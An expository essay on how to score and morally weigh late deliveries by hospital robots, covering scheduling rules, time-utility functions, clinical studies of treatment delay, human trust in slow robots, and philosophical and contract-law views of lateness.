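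The new measure is fast enough to use. Scoring the lane rule with it took 1.64 microseconds per route, about twice as long as with spatial robustness, but the whole planning step took between 355 and 384 milliseconds across all eleven measures.

### Keeping the two margins separate

The weight w sets how many metres count the same as one minute. Schön and Lindemann's spatiotemporal robustness avoids this conversion by returning a set of joint tolerances for distance and time instead of a single score. For the medicine that a nurse had to slide into place, the tolerances were 0.5 metres with time shifts of up to 2 minutes, and 0.1 metres with time shifts of up to 5 minutes.

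Their algorithm computes the set by going through the possible time shifts and finding the largest displacement that each predicate tolerates at each shift. For "and" it keeps the smaller displacement at every shift, and for "or" the larger. Suppose the robot must also keep clear of a trolley, and that this requirement tolerates 0.3 metres with shifts of up to 4 minutes and fails beyond that. When both the delivery and the trolley requirement must hold, the plan tolerates 0.3 metres with a shift of 2 minutes, or 0.1 metres with a shift of 4 minutes. A single score would not show that the trolley limits the plan for short shifts and the delivery limits it for shifts of 3 or 4 minutes.

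Schön and Lindemann found a change of this kind in a simulated F-16 flight. The jet had to avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threatened corridor by step 581, and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet within a later window. The climb limited the displacement that the flight could tolerate for time shifts of less than 30 steps, while the deadline for leaving the corridor limited it for shifts of 30 steps or more. Which part of the plan an engineer should work on therefore depends on how long the expected delays are.

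They also scored a recorded traffic scene in which a vehicle passes a crossing moments before a pedestrian steps onto it. The tolerated displacement fell almost in a straight line as the time shift grew. When they fixed the pedestrian's position on the pavement, the line became a curve. The trade-off between distance and time was then no longer constant, so a single weight such as w can't represent it.

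The algorithm works upwards from the parts of the formula, so it may underestimate the plan's tolerance, but every pair it returns is safe. Scoring the jet's three requirements took about 70 seconds, nearly all of it on the individual predicates. The set is empty once a requirement fails, so it can help a ward choose a plan that withstands delays, but not compare plans that are already late.

### When one task is already hopeless

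The rules differ most when one deadline is out of reach. Suppose medicine A is not ready at the pharmacy and will be late whatever the robot does. Medicines B and C are ready and due somewhat later. The robot has three options:

- Wait for A and deliver it first. A is 40 minutes late, and B and C are 30 minutes late each.
- Deliver B and C on time, then go back for A, which is 60 minutes late.
- Deliver B and C on time and drop A.

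| Rule | Plan it selects |
|---|---|
| Smallest largest delay | wait for A |
| Smallest total delay | A last |
| Smallest average over completed deliveries | drop A |
| Fewest missed deadlines | A last or drop A, tied |
| Weighted cost per late minute | wait for A if its weight is more than three times that of B and C, otherwise A last |
| Strict priority for A, exact minutes | wait for A |
| Strict priority for A, pass or fail | A last or drop A, tied |
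| Spatiotemporal robustness | none, since the set is empty for all three |

Under the minimum, the hopeless task determines the plan. The robot makes two more patients wait half an hour to bring A 20 minutes sooner. The same thing happened in Buyukkocak and Aksaray's simulation, where maximising time robustness made a robot fail all three of its tasks. Strict priority with exact minutes has this effect only if the hopeless task ranks high. If A ranked below B and C, the robot would deliver it last.

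The average over completed deliveries is the most dangerous rule in the table, because never delivering A removes its delay from the average. The average is 33 minutes for waiting, 20 for delivering A last and 0 for never delivering it. A ward that uses an average has to count undelivered medicines too, using a delay it has chosen in advance.

The ties are a less obvious problem. Once A is late, a rule that counts missed deadlines adds no further penalty for it, so the robot has no reason to go back for A, and even a small penalty for battery use is enough to keep it away. Severity bands produce the same tie if the highest band starts at 30 minutes, since 40 minutes, 60 minutes and "never" all fall into it. Adding more bands only makes the tie start at a longer delay, because the highest band has no upper limit. The relaxation metric's cap has the same effect.

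A penalty for each late minute keeps A in the plan for longer, but discounting weakens this effect. With a weight of 1 and the 1 percent discount, the penalty is 45 for bringing A an hour late and 100 for never bringing it. The robot will therefore abandon A if fetching it would add more than 55 in other penalties, and under the vacuum robot's weights a single step of damage to itself adds 200. The ward can prevent a missed delivery by handing A over to a nurse as soon as the planner puts it last.

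## What a minute of delay costs

A fixed penalty per minute late assumes that every late minute does the same harm. To compare harm, a ward needs a cost-of-delay function, which gives the harm a delivery does, or the value it still has, for each possible arrival time. The function need not be a straight line or change at the deadline.

### Time-utility functions

Computer scientists call these functions time-utility functions. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, E. Douglas Jensen devised them in the 1970s for a radar system that never used them. The first major public account was by Jensen, Locke and Tokuda (1985), in *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems*. Each job j has a function Uⱼ(t), the utility of finishing it at time t. Four shapes are common:

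- Step: the job keeps its full value until the deadline and has none afterwards, which describes a firm deadline.
- Linear: the job loses the same amount of value every minute.
- Decaying: the job loses the same fraction of its remaining value every minute, so the first minutes cost the most.
- Peaked: the value rises to a best moment and then falls.

A scheduler looks for the order of jobs with the highest total utility. Suppose a robot has two deliveries that take 10 minutes each. Both would be worth 100 points at minute 0, but delivery A loses one point a minute and delivery B loses half its remaining value every 10 minutes. Doing A first gives 90 + 25 = 115 points, and doing B first gives 50 + 80 = 130, so B should go first. But if the robot is stuck until minute 50, A should go first, because B would then be worth less than 2 points even if the robot did it first.

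A robot can make ten deliveries in more than 3.6 million different sequences, so schedulers usually take a shortcut, such as starting with the job that offers the most utility per minute of work. Ramamritham and Stankovic, in *Scheduling Algorithms and Operating Systems Support for Real-Time Systems*, list "best-effort" scheduling as one of four main approaches. Best-effort scheduling does not guarantee that any particular job will finish on time.

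Weighted tardiness is a simpler alternative. It multiplies each job's tardiness by a weight and adds up the results:

Σ wⱼ × max(0, Cⱼ − dⱼ)

Here Cⱼ is the completion time and dⱼ the deadline. The cost-of-delay function is zero up to the deadline and then rises in a straight line with slope wⱼ. It requires choosing only two numbers per job, dⱼ and wⱼ, but its value grows without limit for a delivery that never arrives. The severity bands in the previous section replace the straight line with fixed steps and set a maximum.

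### The same four runs with three different loads

Suppose the four runs carry a painkiller, an emergency drug or a meal, each due by minute 20. The following invented functions measure harm from 0 to 100, where 100 is the harm if the item never arrives.

- The painkiller's harm rises by one point for each minute after the request, because the patient is in pain throughout. After 100 minutes the pain would have worn off anyway.
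- The emergency drug loses half its remaining value every ten minutes.
- The meal is best at minute 20, when the patient returns from a scan. Each minute early costs two points because the food goes cold, and each minute late costs one.

| Run | Arrival | Minutes late | Painkiller | Emergency drug | Meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | minute 15 | 0 | 15 | 65 | 10 |
| B | minute 21 | 1 | 21 | 77 | 1 |
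| C | minute 35 | 15 | 35 | 91 | 15 |
| D | never | none | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Run A meets the deadline, but the emergency drug has lost 65 percent of its value by then. For the meal, even though run B is late, it does less harm than run A.

The robots' overall ranking can change too. Suppose two robots each carry all three items, and the ward weights the emergency drug ten times as heavily as the others.

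| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller arrives | minute 35 | minute 15 |
| Emergency drug arrives | minute 15 | minute 21 |
| Meal arrives | minute 21 | minute 15 |
| Total minutes late | 16 | 1 |
| Weighted tardiness | 16 | 10 |
| Weighted harm | 686 | 795 |

Robot 2 scores better than Robot 1 on total minutes late and weighted tardiness, but it does more harm. Its delay in delivering the emergency drug causes 120 points more harm than Robot 1's, and 100 of those points accrue between minutes 15 and 20, when tardiness is still zero. If the ward moves the drug's deadline to minute 0, weighted tardiness becomes 166 for Robot 1 and 210 for Robot 2, which correctly ranks Robot 2 as worse.

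### Minutes to a defibrillator

Researchers have measured how outcomes change with delay for a few treatments. One is defibrillation, an electric shock that can stop ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that causes cardiac arrest. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, analysed 3,723 witnessed cardiac arrests outside hospital in the Netherlands. They found that 70 percent of patients who received a shock within 6 minutes of the emergency call survived to leave hospital, compared with 33 percent of those who waited 10 minutes or more.

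After adjustment for age, sex, location and other factors, each extra minute was associated with a 6 percent relative reduction in the chance of survival. That corresponds to a drop of about 4 percentage points for a patient with a 70 percent chance, and about 2 points for a patient with a 33 percent chance. The statistical model assumes the same percentage reduction for every minute, so the study does not establish that survival declines along a smooth curve.

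Other data leave the early part of the curve in doubt. *Delays in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation, Defibrillation, and Epinephrine Administration in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, by Izumida, Imamura and colleagues, covers 86,246 Japanese patients with rhythms that a shock can treat. Among patients who received cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) within 5 minutes of collapse, it compares shocks given 6 to 10 minutes after CPR began with shocks given in the first 5 minutes. The odds of surviving with good brain function were 21 percent lower for the later shocks under one set of adjustments but 14 percent higher under a fuller set. Under both, the odds fell steeply with longer delays, and were 77 and 67 percent lower, respectively, for delays of 21 minutes or more.

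The fuller model adjusts for the use of public defibrillators and the time until an ambulance crew arrived. These factors partly determine how soon a patient gets a shock, so the adjustment may remove some of the effect of speed. *Association Between Immediate Defibrillation and Outcomes in Shockable Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2025) supports an early fall in survival. Among 16,970 matched pairs of Japanese patients, 32.5 percent survived for a month if the shock came within two minutes of starting CPR, compared with 29.1 percent if it came later.

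A study of 477 children whose hearts stopped in hospital, *Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found no association between delay and survival. The estimated change was 1 percent per minute, with a confidence interval that just includes the 6 percent fall in the Dutch data. Half of the children received a shock within about a minute, so the study provides little evidence about long delays.

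Extending a curve beyond the delays that researchers observed is risky. *Timing is survival*, a 2026 simulation for four Norwegian municipalities, assumes that survival decays exponentially with ambulance response time. Its baseline survival rate for Bergen, where the average response takes 10.2 minutes, is 47.7 percent. If every call came ten minutes earlier, the formula would give 98.5 percent. The survival rate among the Dutch patients who received a shock within six minutes was far lower.

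Even a single drug can have different delay curves, depending on the patient's heart rhythm. *Association Between Epinephrine Administration Timing and Outcomes in Adult Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* is a 2026 meta-analysis of adrenaline (epinephrine). For rhythms that a shock can treat, the odds of a good outcome fell steadily with delay, and at 20 minutes they were about half those at 10. For other rhythms, the odds barely changed between 5 and 15 minutes and then fell more steeply. Each curve is based on only four studies, which started timing at different moments. The paper warns against treating the flat stretch as a period when delay is safe, so a planner should not use it as spare time.

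### Hours to antibiotics

Treatment delays in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are measured in hours rather than minutes. Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, followed 29,647 adults at 67 hospitals in Michigan. They counted antibiotics as timely if given within 3 hours of arrival for patients with low blood pressure and within 5 hours for the others. After adjustment, 18.9 percent of patients who received timely antibiotics died within 30 days, compared with 21.0 percent of those treated later.

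For patients with low blood pressure, the same comparison gave 32.1 and 32.9 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But when Conlon and colleagues used the actual time instead of a cut-off, mortality in this group rose more steeply over the first six hours than in the other patients, a pattern the yes-or-no deadline had hidden. They think the relationship is probably continuous, with no clear threshold.

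Other studies suggest different relationships between delay and risk. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, which covers 15,317 patients, the risk of death rose more noticeably after about three hours. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, a study of 19,515 children, links higher mortality to delays of more than 330 minutes. Of the 42 studies in the review *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, eight found an association only at certain cut-offs or in certain groups of patients. One of these eight found a significant difference between treatment before and after three hours, but not before and after one hour.

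Much of the dispute concerns which patients get their antibiotics late. Those without obvious signs of infection tend to wait longer and may also be more seriously ill, which would make delay look more harmful than it is. But doctors treat patients sooner if they look close to death, which would make delay look less harmful. In the study of 15,317 patients, 35.9 percent of those who received antibiotics within an hour died in hospital, compared with 47.4 percent of the rest. After adjustment, early treatment was associated with only a 6 percent lower rate of death. Conlon and colleagues recorded symptoms to help account for differences between the patients and still found a benefit, but they acknowledge that other differences may remain.

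A rough calculation shows how much the harm from a minute's delay varies. In the Michigan patients without low blood pressure, the median wait was 2.4 hours in the timely group and 7.8 hours in the delayed group, and mortality differed by 2.2 percentage points. If the delay caused that whole difference and each hour counted equally, a robot that brought antibiotics 15 minutes late would cause about one extra death per thousand patients. A one-minute delay to antibiotics would then do several hundred times less harm than a one-minute delay to a defibrillator.

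### How people react to a slow robot

Delay also affects whether people are willing to use a robot. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2023) asked people to identify emotions in photographs of faces. A partner first announced how long it would take to answer, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant then chose whether to let the partner answer. In an online experiment with 100 people, the partner was supposedly an AI, a robot or a human. In a second experiment, 19 students sat opposite a real robot.

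In both experiments, people trusted the partner less and relied on it less as the wait grew. The link was weaker in person, where waiting time explained 7 percent of the variation in trust and 15 percent in reliance. Online, waiting time and the type of partner together explained more than half of each. Averaging may account for some of this gap, since each online data point combined results from about 15 people and each in-person point from about four. Participants could also answer the question themselves, so refusing to wait 20 seconds may have been a sensible way to save time.

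People seem to distinguish a late success from a failure. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a bottle in the bin. Before and after the first video, participants bet on the robot or on a coin toss, and the researchers scored each bet from −5 to 5 based on the participant's choice and confidence. When the arm froze for 15 seconds and then gave up, the average score fell by 2.46. When it froze for 15 seconds and then finished the job, the score rose by 1.60, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rise of 1.31 for an arm that never froze. But the bets paid out for success at any speed, so they could not measure how much the wait annoyed people.

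A short wait can even make a reply seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each chatbot reply. People rated the replies less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31 percent took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking and 14 percent suspected a technical problem. The benefit may not extend to robots, because a patient is less likely to assume that a robot waiting at a lift is thinking.

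*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a ward delivery. A service robot brought 40 people the materials for making bags of sweets. On two of its three rounds, it stopped too far away to hand over some of the items and had to deliver them again with an apology. Participants preferred an apology adapted to their apparent emotions over a scripted one. The robot made the same mistake in both rounds, so the comparison measures the effect of adapting the apology, not the effect of the delay.

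How long people will wait depends on the task. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a robot remotely became slower and less accurate once the delay passed 200 to 300 milliseconds. In *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025), replies took 1.35 seconds on average and up to 4.88 seconds, and the delays made the conversation feel less natural. Maehigashi and Yamada cite older findings that the attention of people waiting for a computer drifts after about 10 seconds and that most give up after 16.

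These experiments do not show how long a hospital patient would tolerate waiting for medicine. The longest wait tested was 20 seconds, a third of the delay in run B, and the participants were not in pain. Tolerance is also a poor guide to harm, since a patient may wait calmly for an antibiotic they need urgently.

### Calibrating the score

To estimate the harm from a delay, a ward first has to decide when the clock starts. A robot's clock starts at the nurse's request, but the patient may already have been ill for some time. If the value of a delivery decays exponentially, starting the clock late multiplies all the remaining values by the same factor, so it does not change which of two deliveries of the same drug is better or by what ratio. A late start matters much more if harm begins at a threshold. For example, if harm begins 30 minutes after the first symptoms and the nurse makes the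 request 15 minutes after them, a delivery 20 minutes after the request is 5 minutes too late.

The ward also needs to know when the patient receives the treatment. If a nurse is busy until minute 30, a medicine that arrives at minute 21 does no more good than one that arrives at minute 29. Scoring the deliveries by the robot's arrival times alone would overstate the harm of the later one.

A planner must also measure harm on an absolute scale before adding it up across patients. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, a 2026 registry study, found that bystander CPR was associated with a 12.2-point increase in the percentage of patients who survived with good brain function when bystanders called an ambulance one minute after the collapse. When they called after more than five minutes, the increase was 3.8 points. The relative effect showed no sign of changing.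 A planner that used the relative effect would therefore treat a patient from each group as equally urgent, although the absolute benefit of CPR is about three times as large for the patient with the earlier call.

Finally, the data must cover the delays the robot might cause, including deliveries that never arrive, and separate the effect of delay from differences between patients. For cardiac arrest and sepsis, researchers have tens of thousands of records and still disagree about the shape of the curve relating delay to outcome. A ward is unlikely to have comparable data on late painkillers or meals. Deliberately delaying an emergency drug in a trial would be unethical. Even good outcome data would not show when a delay wrongs someone without harming them.

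If a later arrival is never better, run B is at least as good as run C, and run C is at least as good as run D, whatever function we use to score delay. Likewise, a robot that delivers every item at least as early as another robot is at least as good. The assumption fails for a meal that can arrive too early.

When each robot is earlier with some items, as in the example above, the ward can try a range of plausible functions. With the drug's weight at 10, Robot 1 does less harm for any half-life of the drug's value from 5 to 30 minutes, so the ward doesn't need an exact figure. With a half-life of 2 minutes, the drug is almost worthless by minute 15, and Robot 2 does less harm because its painkiller arrives sooner. The ward would then need a pharmacist to say whether the drug loses its value in a couple of minutes or in ten, which is much easier than specifying the exact shape of the curve.

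## Whether a lateness score captures the moral weight of delay

Suppose the ward's pharmacists have agreed on a cost-of-delay function for each drug and a weight for each delivery's importance. The robot can then score the harm done by each late delivery. Whether that score also measures how badly the ward wronged the patient is a question for moral philosophy and for contract law, in which judges have ruled on late performance for centuries.

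### The case for a score

The best reason to think a score could grade wrongs is that people already do. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, accepts that an act is either wrong or not, but argues that some wrongs are more serious than others and call for more guilt, blame and punishment. He compares this to height: a person is either over six feet tall or not, but someone who is six foot ten is over by much more than someone who is six foot one. Similarly, a robot either misses a deadline or doesn't, but it can miss by a little or a lot.

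Grading lateness also helps when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can deliver medicine by ramp or by one of two lifts. One lift will get the medicine there on time and the other will stick, making the delivery an hour late, but the robot can't tell which is which. The ramp is certain to make the delivery 3 minutes late. A planner that minimises the chance of missing the deadline picks a lift, because the ramp always misses it. A planner that minimises expected tardiness picks the ramp, because the expected delay is 3 minutes by ramp and 30 minutes by lift.

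Hurka discusses a medical case with the same structure, from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can give a patient one of three drugs. One of the first two would cure him and the other would kill him, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. The third is safe and would cure him almost entirely. That drug is clearly the right choice on the doctor's evidence, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. Peter Graham explains this by saying that a conscientious person minimises the expected seriousness of wrongdoing rather than its probability.

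A score also makes the choice easy to check. The arrival times and the pharmacists' function are both on record, so anyone can recalculate the result. A patient's family who think the ward undervalues pain can dispute the weight given to painkillers more easily than they could dispute a porter's hunch.

Scalar consequentialists such as Alastair Norcross should find this case especially attractive. They hold that acts are better or worse than their alternatives, depending on the consequences, and that there is no further basic fact about whether an act was right or wrong. For them, a well-calibrated harm score leaves out nothing basic. But it would not be a lateness score, because the harm of waiting for the painkiller starts at the request. The deadline at minute 20 matters only because people have planned around it.

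Hurka's treatment of duties to do good also uses a baseline other than the deadline, namely the most good the person could have done. In his example, someone who ought to save ten people from drowning saves only six, so as not to miss the start of a television show, and the seriousness of the wrong is the gap of four people. Run C delivered at minute 35, which was 15 minutes late. If the earliest possible arrival was minute 33, the robot fell 2 minutes short of what it could have done. If the earliest was minute 15, it fell 20 minutes short, but its lateness is the same. A ward can capture this difference by logging the earliest possible arrival, which the planner often calculates anyway.

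### Fifteen minutes for a good reason

Suppose two robots each brought a painkiller at minute 35. The first had stopped beside a patient who had fallen, called a nurse and stayed until the nurse came. The second had run out of power because a technician forgot to charge it. The people waiting were in equal pain, so the two delays did equal harm.

*The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) gives the standard account of the first delay. A prima facie duty is a consideration, such as having made a promise, that would settle what someone ought to do if no other consideration applied. When two conflict, the person has to judge which is "more of a duty". Ross would break a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident. On this view, the ward did nothing wrong, all things considered, when its robot stopped.

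Subtracting the harm of the delay from the value of the help gives the right result for choosing what to do. If 15 minutes of pain counts as -15 points and staying with the fallen patient counts as +40, stopping has a net score of 25. But Ross adds that someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and still has a duty to make it up to the promisee. The net score doesn't show that the ward owes the waiting patient an apology. A defender of the score can reply that the ward should use the net score to make choices and keep a separate list of unmet promises for making amends, which works, although the list contains names and is not a score.

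Another option is to write the exception into the duty, as in "deliver within 20 minutes unless someone needs urgent help". Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, use a logic in which one rule can override another, partly because they need to distinguish exceptions from violations. With this exception, the first robot violated nothing and has nothing to make up for. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether Ross is right about the apology.

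Built-in exceptions also make it harder to grade the cases that fall just outside them. Hurka's example is a duty not to kill an innocent person except to save at least twenty lives. A doctor who kills one person to save five and a doctor who kills one to save two break this duty equally, though the second killing seems worse. Similarly, an exception for "urgent help" covers neither a robot that stops to hold a door for someone on crutches nor one that stops to play music for a visitor, so both delays count as equal violations.

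A score has to account for delays whose reason was good but not good enough to justify them, and Hurka describes three ways to do so. The absolute-strength view counts only the strength of the duty that the act violated. The gap view subtracts the strength of any duty that the act fulfilled. The mixed view combines the two, here with equal weight.

| Act | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
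| Violates a duty of strength 10, fulfils one of 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Violates a duty of strength 6, fulfils one of 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The gap view ranks the second act as worse, and the other two rank the first as worse. Hurka prefers the gap view for duties to do good and the mixed view for duties such as not killing, not stealing and keeping promises. One of his reasons is a case from Brad Cokelet, in which someone steals money to pay a debt. Paying the debt doesn't seem to make the theft much less serious. But Hurka says he has no decisive argument against using the gap view everywhere. A ward scoring a porter who skipped a promised delivery to do a colleague a favour would therefore have to pick a formula that philosophers still dispute.

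Promises cause a further difficulty, because Ross denies that their moral force comes from the good they do. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thinks the promise should be kept, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. Utilitarians answer that broken promises also damage trust, so the true totals favour keeping the promise. Ross replies that some benefit would slightly outweigh even that damage, and the utilitarian would then have to break the promise. He also imagines two men dying alone together. One can still owe it to the other to keep his word, even though nobody else's trust is at stake.

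A ward could handle all of these examples by giving every promised delivery a fixed bonus, but the size of the bonus would be hard to choose. Ross finds no general rules for how stringent one duty is compared with another, so staff would have to judge the size case by case instead of calculating it. Recording those judgements would still make them easier to challenge.

### Harm, wrong and blame

The forgotten charger shows why the ward needs to distinguish how bad the delay was for the patient, whether it wronged the patient, and whether anyone deserves blame. These differences are easier to see when the same 15-minute delay has another cause, such as a well-maintained lift failing without warning or a nurse holding the robot back because she dislikes the patient.

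| Cause of the delay | Extra pain | Did the ward wrong the patient? | Who deserves blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot helps someone who fell | 15 minutes | no, though it owes some amends | nobody |
| Technician forgets to charge it | 15 minutes | yes | the technician |
| Lift fails without warning | 15 minutes | disputed | nobody |
| Nurse holds it back out of spite | 15 minutes | yes | the nurse, and more than the technician |

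The lift row is disputed because philosophers disagree about what a promise requires. Ross discusses a promise to return a book to a friend. He argues that he does his duty only if the friend receives the book. If it doesn't arrive, he has not done his duty, even if he aimed to get it there, did what would probably succeed, and could not be blamed. Someone who thinks that a duty requires only reasonable care would write "no" in the lift row.

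The last row differs from the second in motive. Hurka notes that motive, culpable ignorance and duress can change how much blame a person deserves for the same wrong, and on many views they don't change how serious the wrong is.

Recording delay and culpability in separate columns avoids two problems with multiplying them together. If the culpability factor ran from 0 for the lift to 1 for the spiteful nurse, the product for the lift would be 0, and the record would not show that the patient waited 15 minutes. The product would also be 0 if the technician forgot the charger but the robot arrived on time with its last few percent of battery, even though the technician was as careless as if it had been late.

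Experiments suggest that people don't judge lateness in proportion to the length of the delay. The University of Toronto's *Missing a deadline has a bigger impact than you might think* describes 18 studies by David Fang and Sam Maglio, in which people rated identical pieces of work after learning when each had been submitted. They gave late work lower ratings and thought its author less competent, but they judged work a week late no more harshly than work a day late. A poster by Fang (2022) reports that even an hour's delay lowered the ratings. The reason for the delay did matter. Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden costs of missed deadlines* reports no penalty when the cause was jury duty, and a larger penalty for giving no reason than for admitting to forgetting.

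These results describe how people react, which may not be how they ought to react. In one of the studies, school students gave lower marks to late entries in an art contest even though the researchers had told them to consider only the art.

### Duties that lapse and duties that persist

A baker brings a wedding cake the day after the party, and a reader returns a borrowed book the day after it was due. Both are one day late, but the reader still had to return the book, while the baker no longer had any reason to bring the cake.

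Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express this difference. Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, and other early work combined it with a temporal logic of branching futures. A common formula in such logics is OBL(φ U δ), which makes it a violation if the deadline δ arrives before anyone has achieved φ. Governatori and colleagues object that this formula leaves open what happens next, so they use separate rules for how a duty starts, ends and fails. For the medicine, with time in whole minutes, the rules would be:

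- A request at minute 0 creates a duty to deliver, from minute 0 onwards with no end date.
- Delivery at minute t ends the duty from minute t+1.
- If the duty is still in force at minute 21, there is a violation.

In run A the duty ends at minute 16, before any violation. In run C the robot violates the duty at minute 21, but the duty stays in force until the robot arrives at minute 35. In run D the duty is still in force when the record ends. For the cake, only the first rule changes, so that the duty starts with the order and ends at the wedding. A baker who misses the wedding has violated the duty but no longer has to deliver.

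Extra rules can add sanctions for missing a deadline. A customer who misses an invoice's due date owes a fine as well as the original payment, whereas a couple whose cake doesn't arrive in time no longer have to pay for it. *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, treats deadlines, violations and sanctions as parts of contracts between software agents.

Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by four yes-or-no features: whether the rule is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achieving something once or maintaining it throughout, whether there is an explicit sanction, and whether it persists. They find that nine of the sixteen combinations make sense. The corridor from an earlier section falls under a maintenance obligation, which by definition stops at the deadline. Some deadlines involve no obligation. Their example is a traveller who wants to go to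 Rome, and the last train there leaves at 22:05. A traveller who reached the platform at 22:06 would be a minute late without having wronged anyone.

Scoring can capture part of this with a step-shaped harm curve, on which a late cake scores the same as no cake, but the shape of the curve doesn't determine whether the duty persists. If the book's owner has since bought another copy, a further week's delay may do her no harm, but the borrower must still return hers. The couple might enjoy the cake the next day but still be entitled to turn the baker away. The ward therefore has to tell the robot separately which duties persist. The duty to bring a painkiller does, while a duty to bring a sedative for a scan lapses once the scan has gone ahead without it. After that, a robot that kept trying to reduce its lateness would bring a sedative to someone who no longer needed it.

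### When time is of the essence

Contract lawyers also have to judge how much a delay matters, and they use both a graded remedy, damages, and a yes-or-no one, the right to end the contract. Under the English rules described in Stannard (2005), *So What if Time Is of the Essence?*, anyone who performs late without a good excuse owes damages. If time is "of the essence", the other party may also end the contract for even a slight delay. Otherwise they may end it only if the delay is so serious that it goes to the root of the contract.

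The first rule can be severe. In *Union Eagle Ltd v. Golden Achievement Ltd* (1997), a buyer of land in Hong Kong had to complete the purchase by 5 p.m. under a contract that made time of the essence. The buyer offered the money ten minutes late, the seller refused it and withdrew, and the Privy Council declined to enforce the sale.

The damages rule caused confusion for most of the twentieth century. A textbook of 1906 taught that where time was not of the essence, a late party broke the contract only after an unreasonable delay. Stannard traces this to a misreading of a case from 1884. The House of Lords rejected the idea in *Raineri v Miles*. Wiejski had completed a house sale late, which made Miles late with the next sale in the chain. Time was not of the essence and the sale eventually went through, but Wiejski still had to compensate Miles. Lord Edmund-Davies remarked that judges had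 never held "that a man who had broken his word had kept it". A ward would make the same mistake if it extended a deadline from minute 20 to minute 35 in its planner and then reported that it had kept its original promise.

Damages depend on the loss, so a calibrated score could help to estimate them. The right to end the contract is harder to score because the law lets the other party choose whether to use it. A large penalty at the deadline could represent how much the late party stands to lose, but it wouldn't show who may choose. On the ward, a nurse might gain the right to cancel the robot's delivery at minute 20 and fetch the medicine herself. The robot would then need to ask her whether to continue, even if it was only slightly late.

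That yes-or-no decision can still depend on matters of degree. LAGBD's *Suspend performance or terminate a contract for material breach under US law* lists factors for deciding whether a breach is serious enough to end a contract. The most important is how much of the expected benefit the other party has lost, which a score might measure. Others include how likely the late party is to put things right and whether it has acted in good faith, which nobody can determine from timing alone.

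### Notice, consent and concealment

Suppose two more painkillers arrive at minute 35. In the first case, a nurse told the patient at minute 5 that the robot would be 15 minutes late, and the patient agreed to wait. In the second, staff also knew at minute 5 but left the bedside screen showing "arriving on time" until minute 20.

The natural fix for the first case is to change the deadline. If the patient freely agreed to minute 35, the medicine arrived on time and its lateness is zero. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, includes a similar rule. A party whose duty depends on an event happening by a certain time may waive the requirement altogether or allow more time.

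But consent can be narrower than it looks. In an illustration in the *Restatement*, a landlord has promised to clear some property out of a building, and the tenant need not pay rent until it is gone. If the tenant says he will pay while some of it is still there, he gives up his right to withhold the rent, but the landlord must still remove the rest. Similarly, a patient who says at minute 21 that she will still take the painkiller has agreed to accept it late without agreeing that the delay was acceptable. If her only alternative was more pain, her agreement shows very little.

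Giving notice of a delay does less than agreeing on a new deadline, because the original deadline still stands. Notice can reduce harm, since a patient who knows about the delay can ask for something from the ward's own stock, and a harm function can include that benefit. But in Fang and Maglio's studies, people who warned their manager in advance got no better ratings than those who didn't.

Notice can also work against the late party. Stannard describes how, when time was not of the essence in a contract and one party is late, the other may serve a notice setting a new time limit. Further delay can then count as evidence that the late party has abandoned the contract. If a nurse sends a message at minute 21 that she will fetch the medicine herself unless it comes by minute 30, minute 31 matters in a way it did not before, although the harm curve is the same.

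The false message on the screen is a separate wrong. Ross counts not lying among the duties of fidelity, and the staff would have misled the patient even if the robot had made up the time and arrived at minute 20. An engineer could represent the deception as extra minutes, perhaps 30 for each false message, but the ward could then offset a lie by delivering a little faster elsewhere. The best defence of such a penalty is that a large enough one would stop staff from making that trade, but a rule against false messages is a simpler way to stop it altogether.

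### What a scale of wrongness would need

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent comparisons and what those numbers mean. It distinguishes several kinds of scale, three of which matter here.

| Scale | What the numbers represent | Permitted changes to the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | which of two delays is worse | any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | also which of two differences is larger | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant |
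| Ratio | also how many times worse one delay is | multiplying by a positive number |

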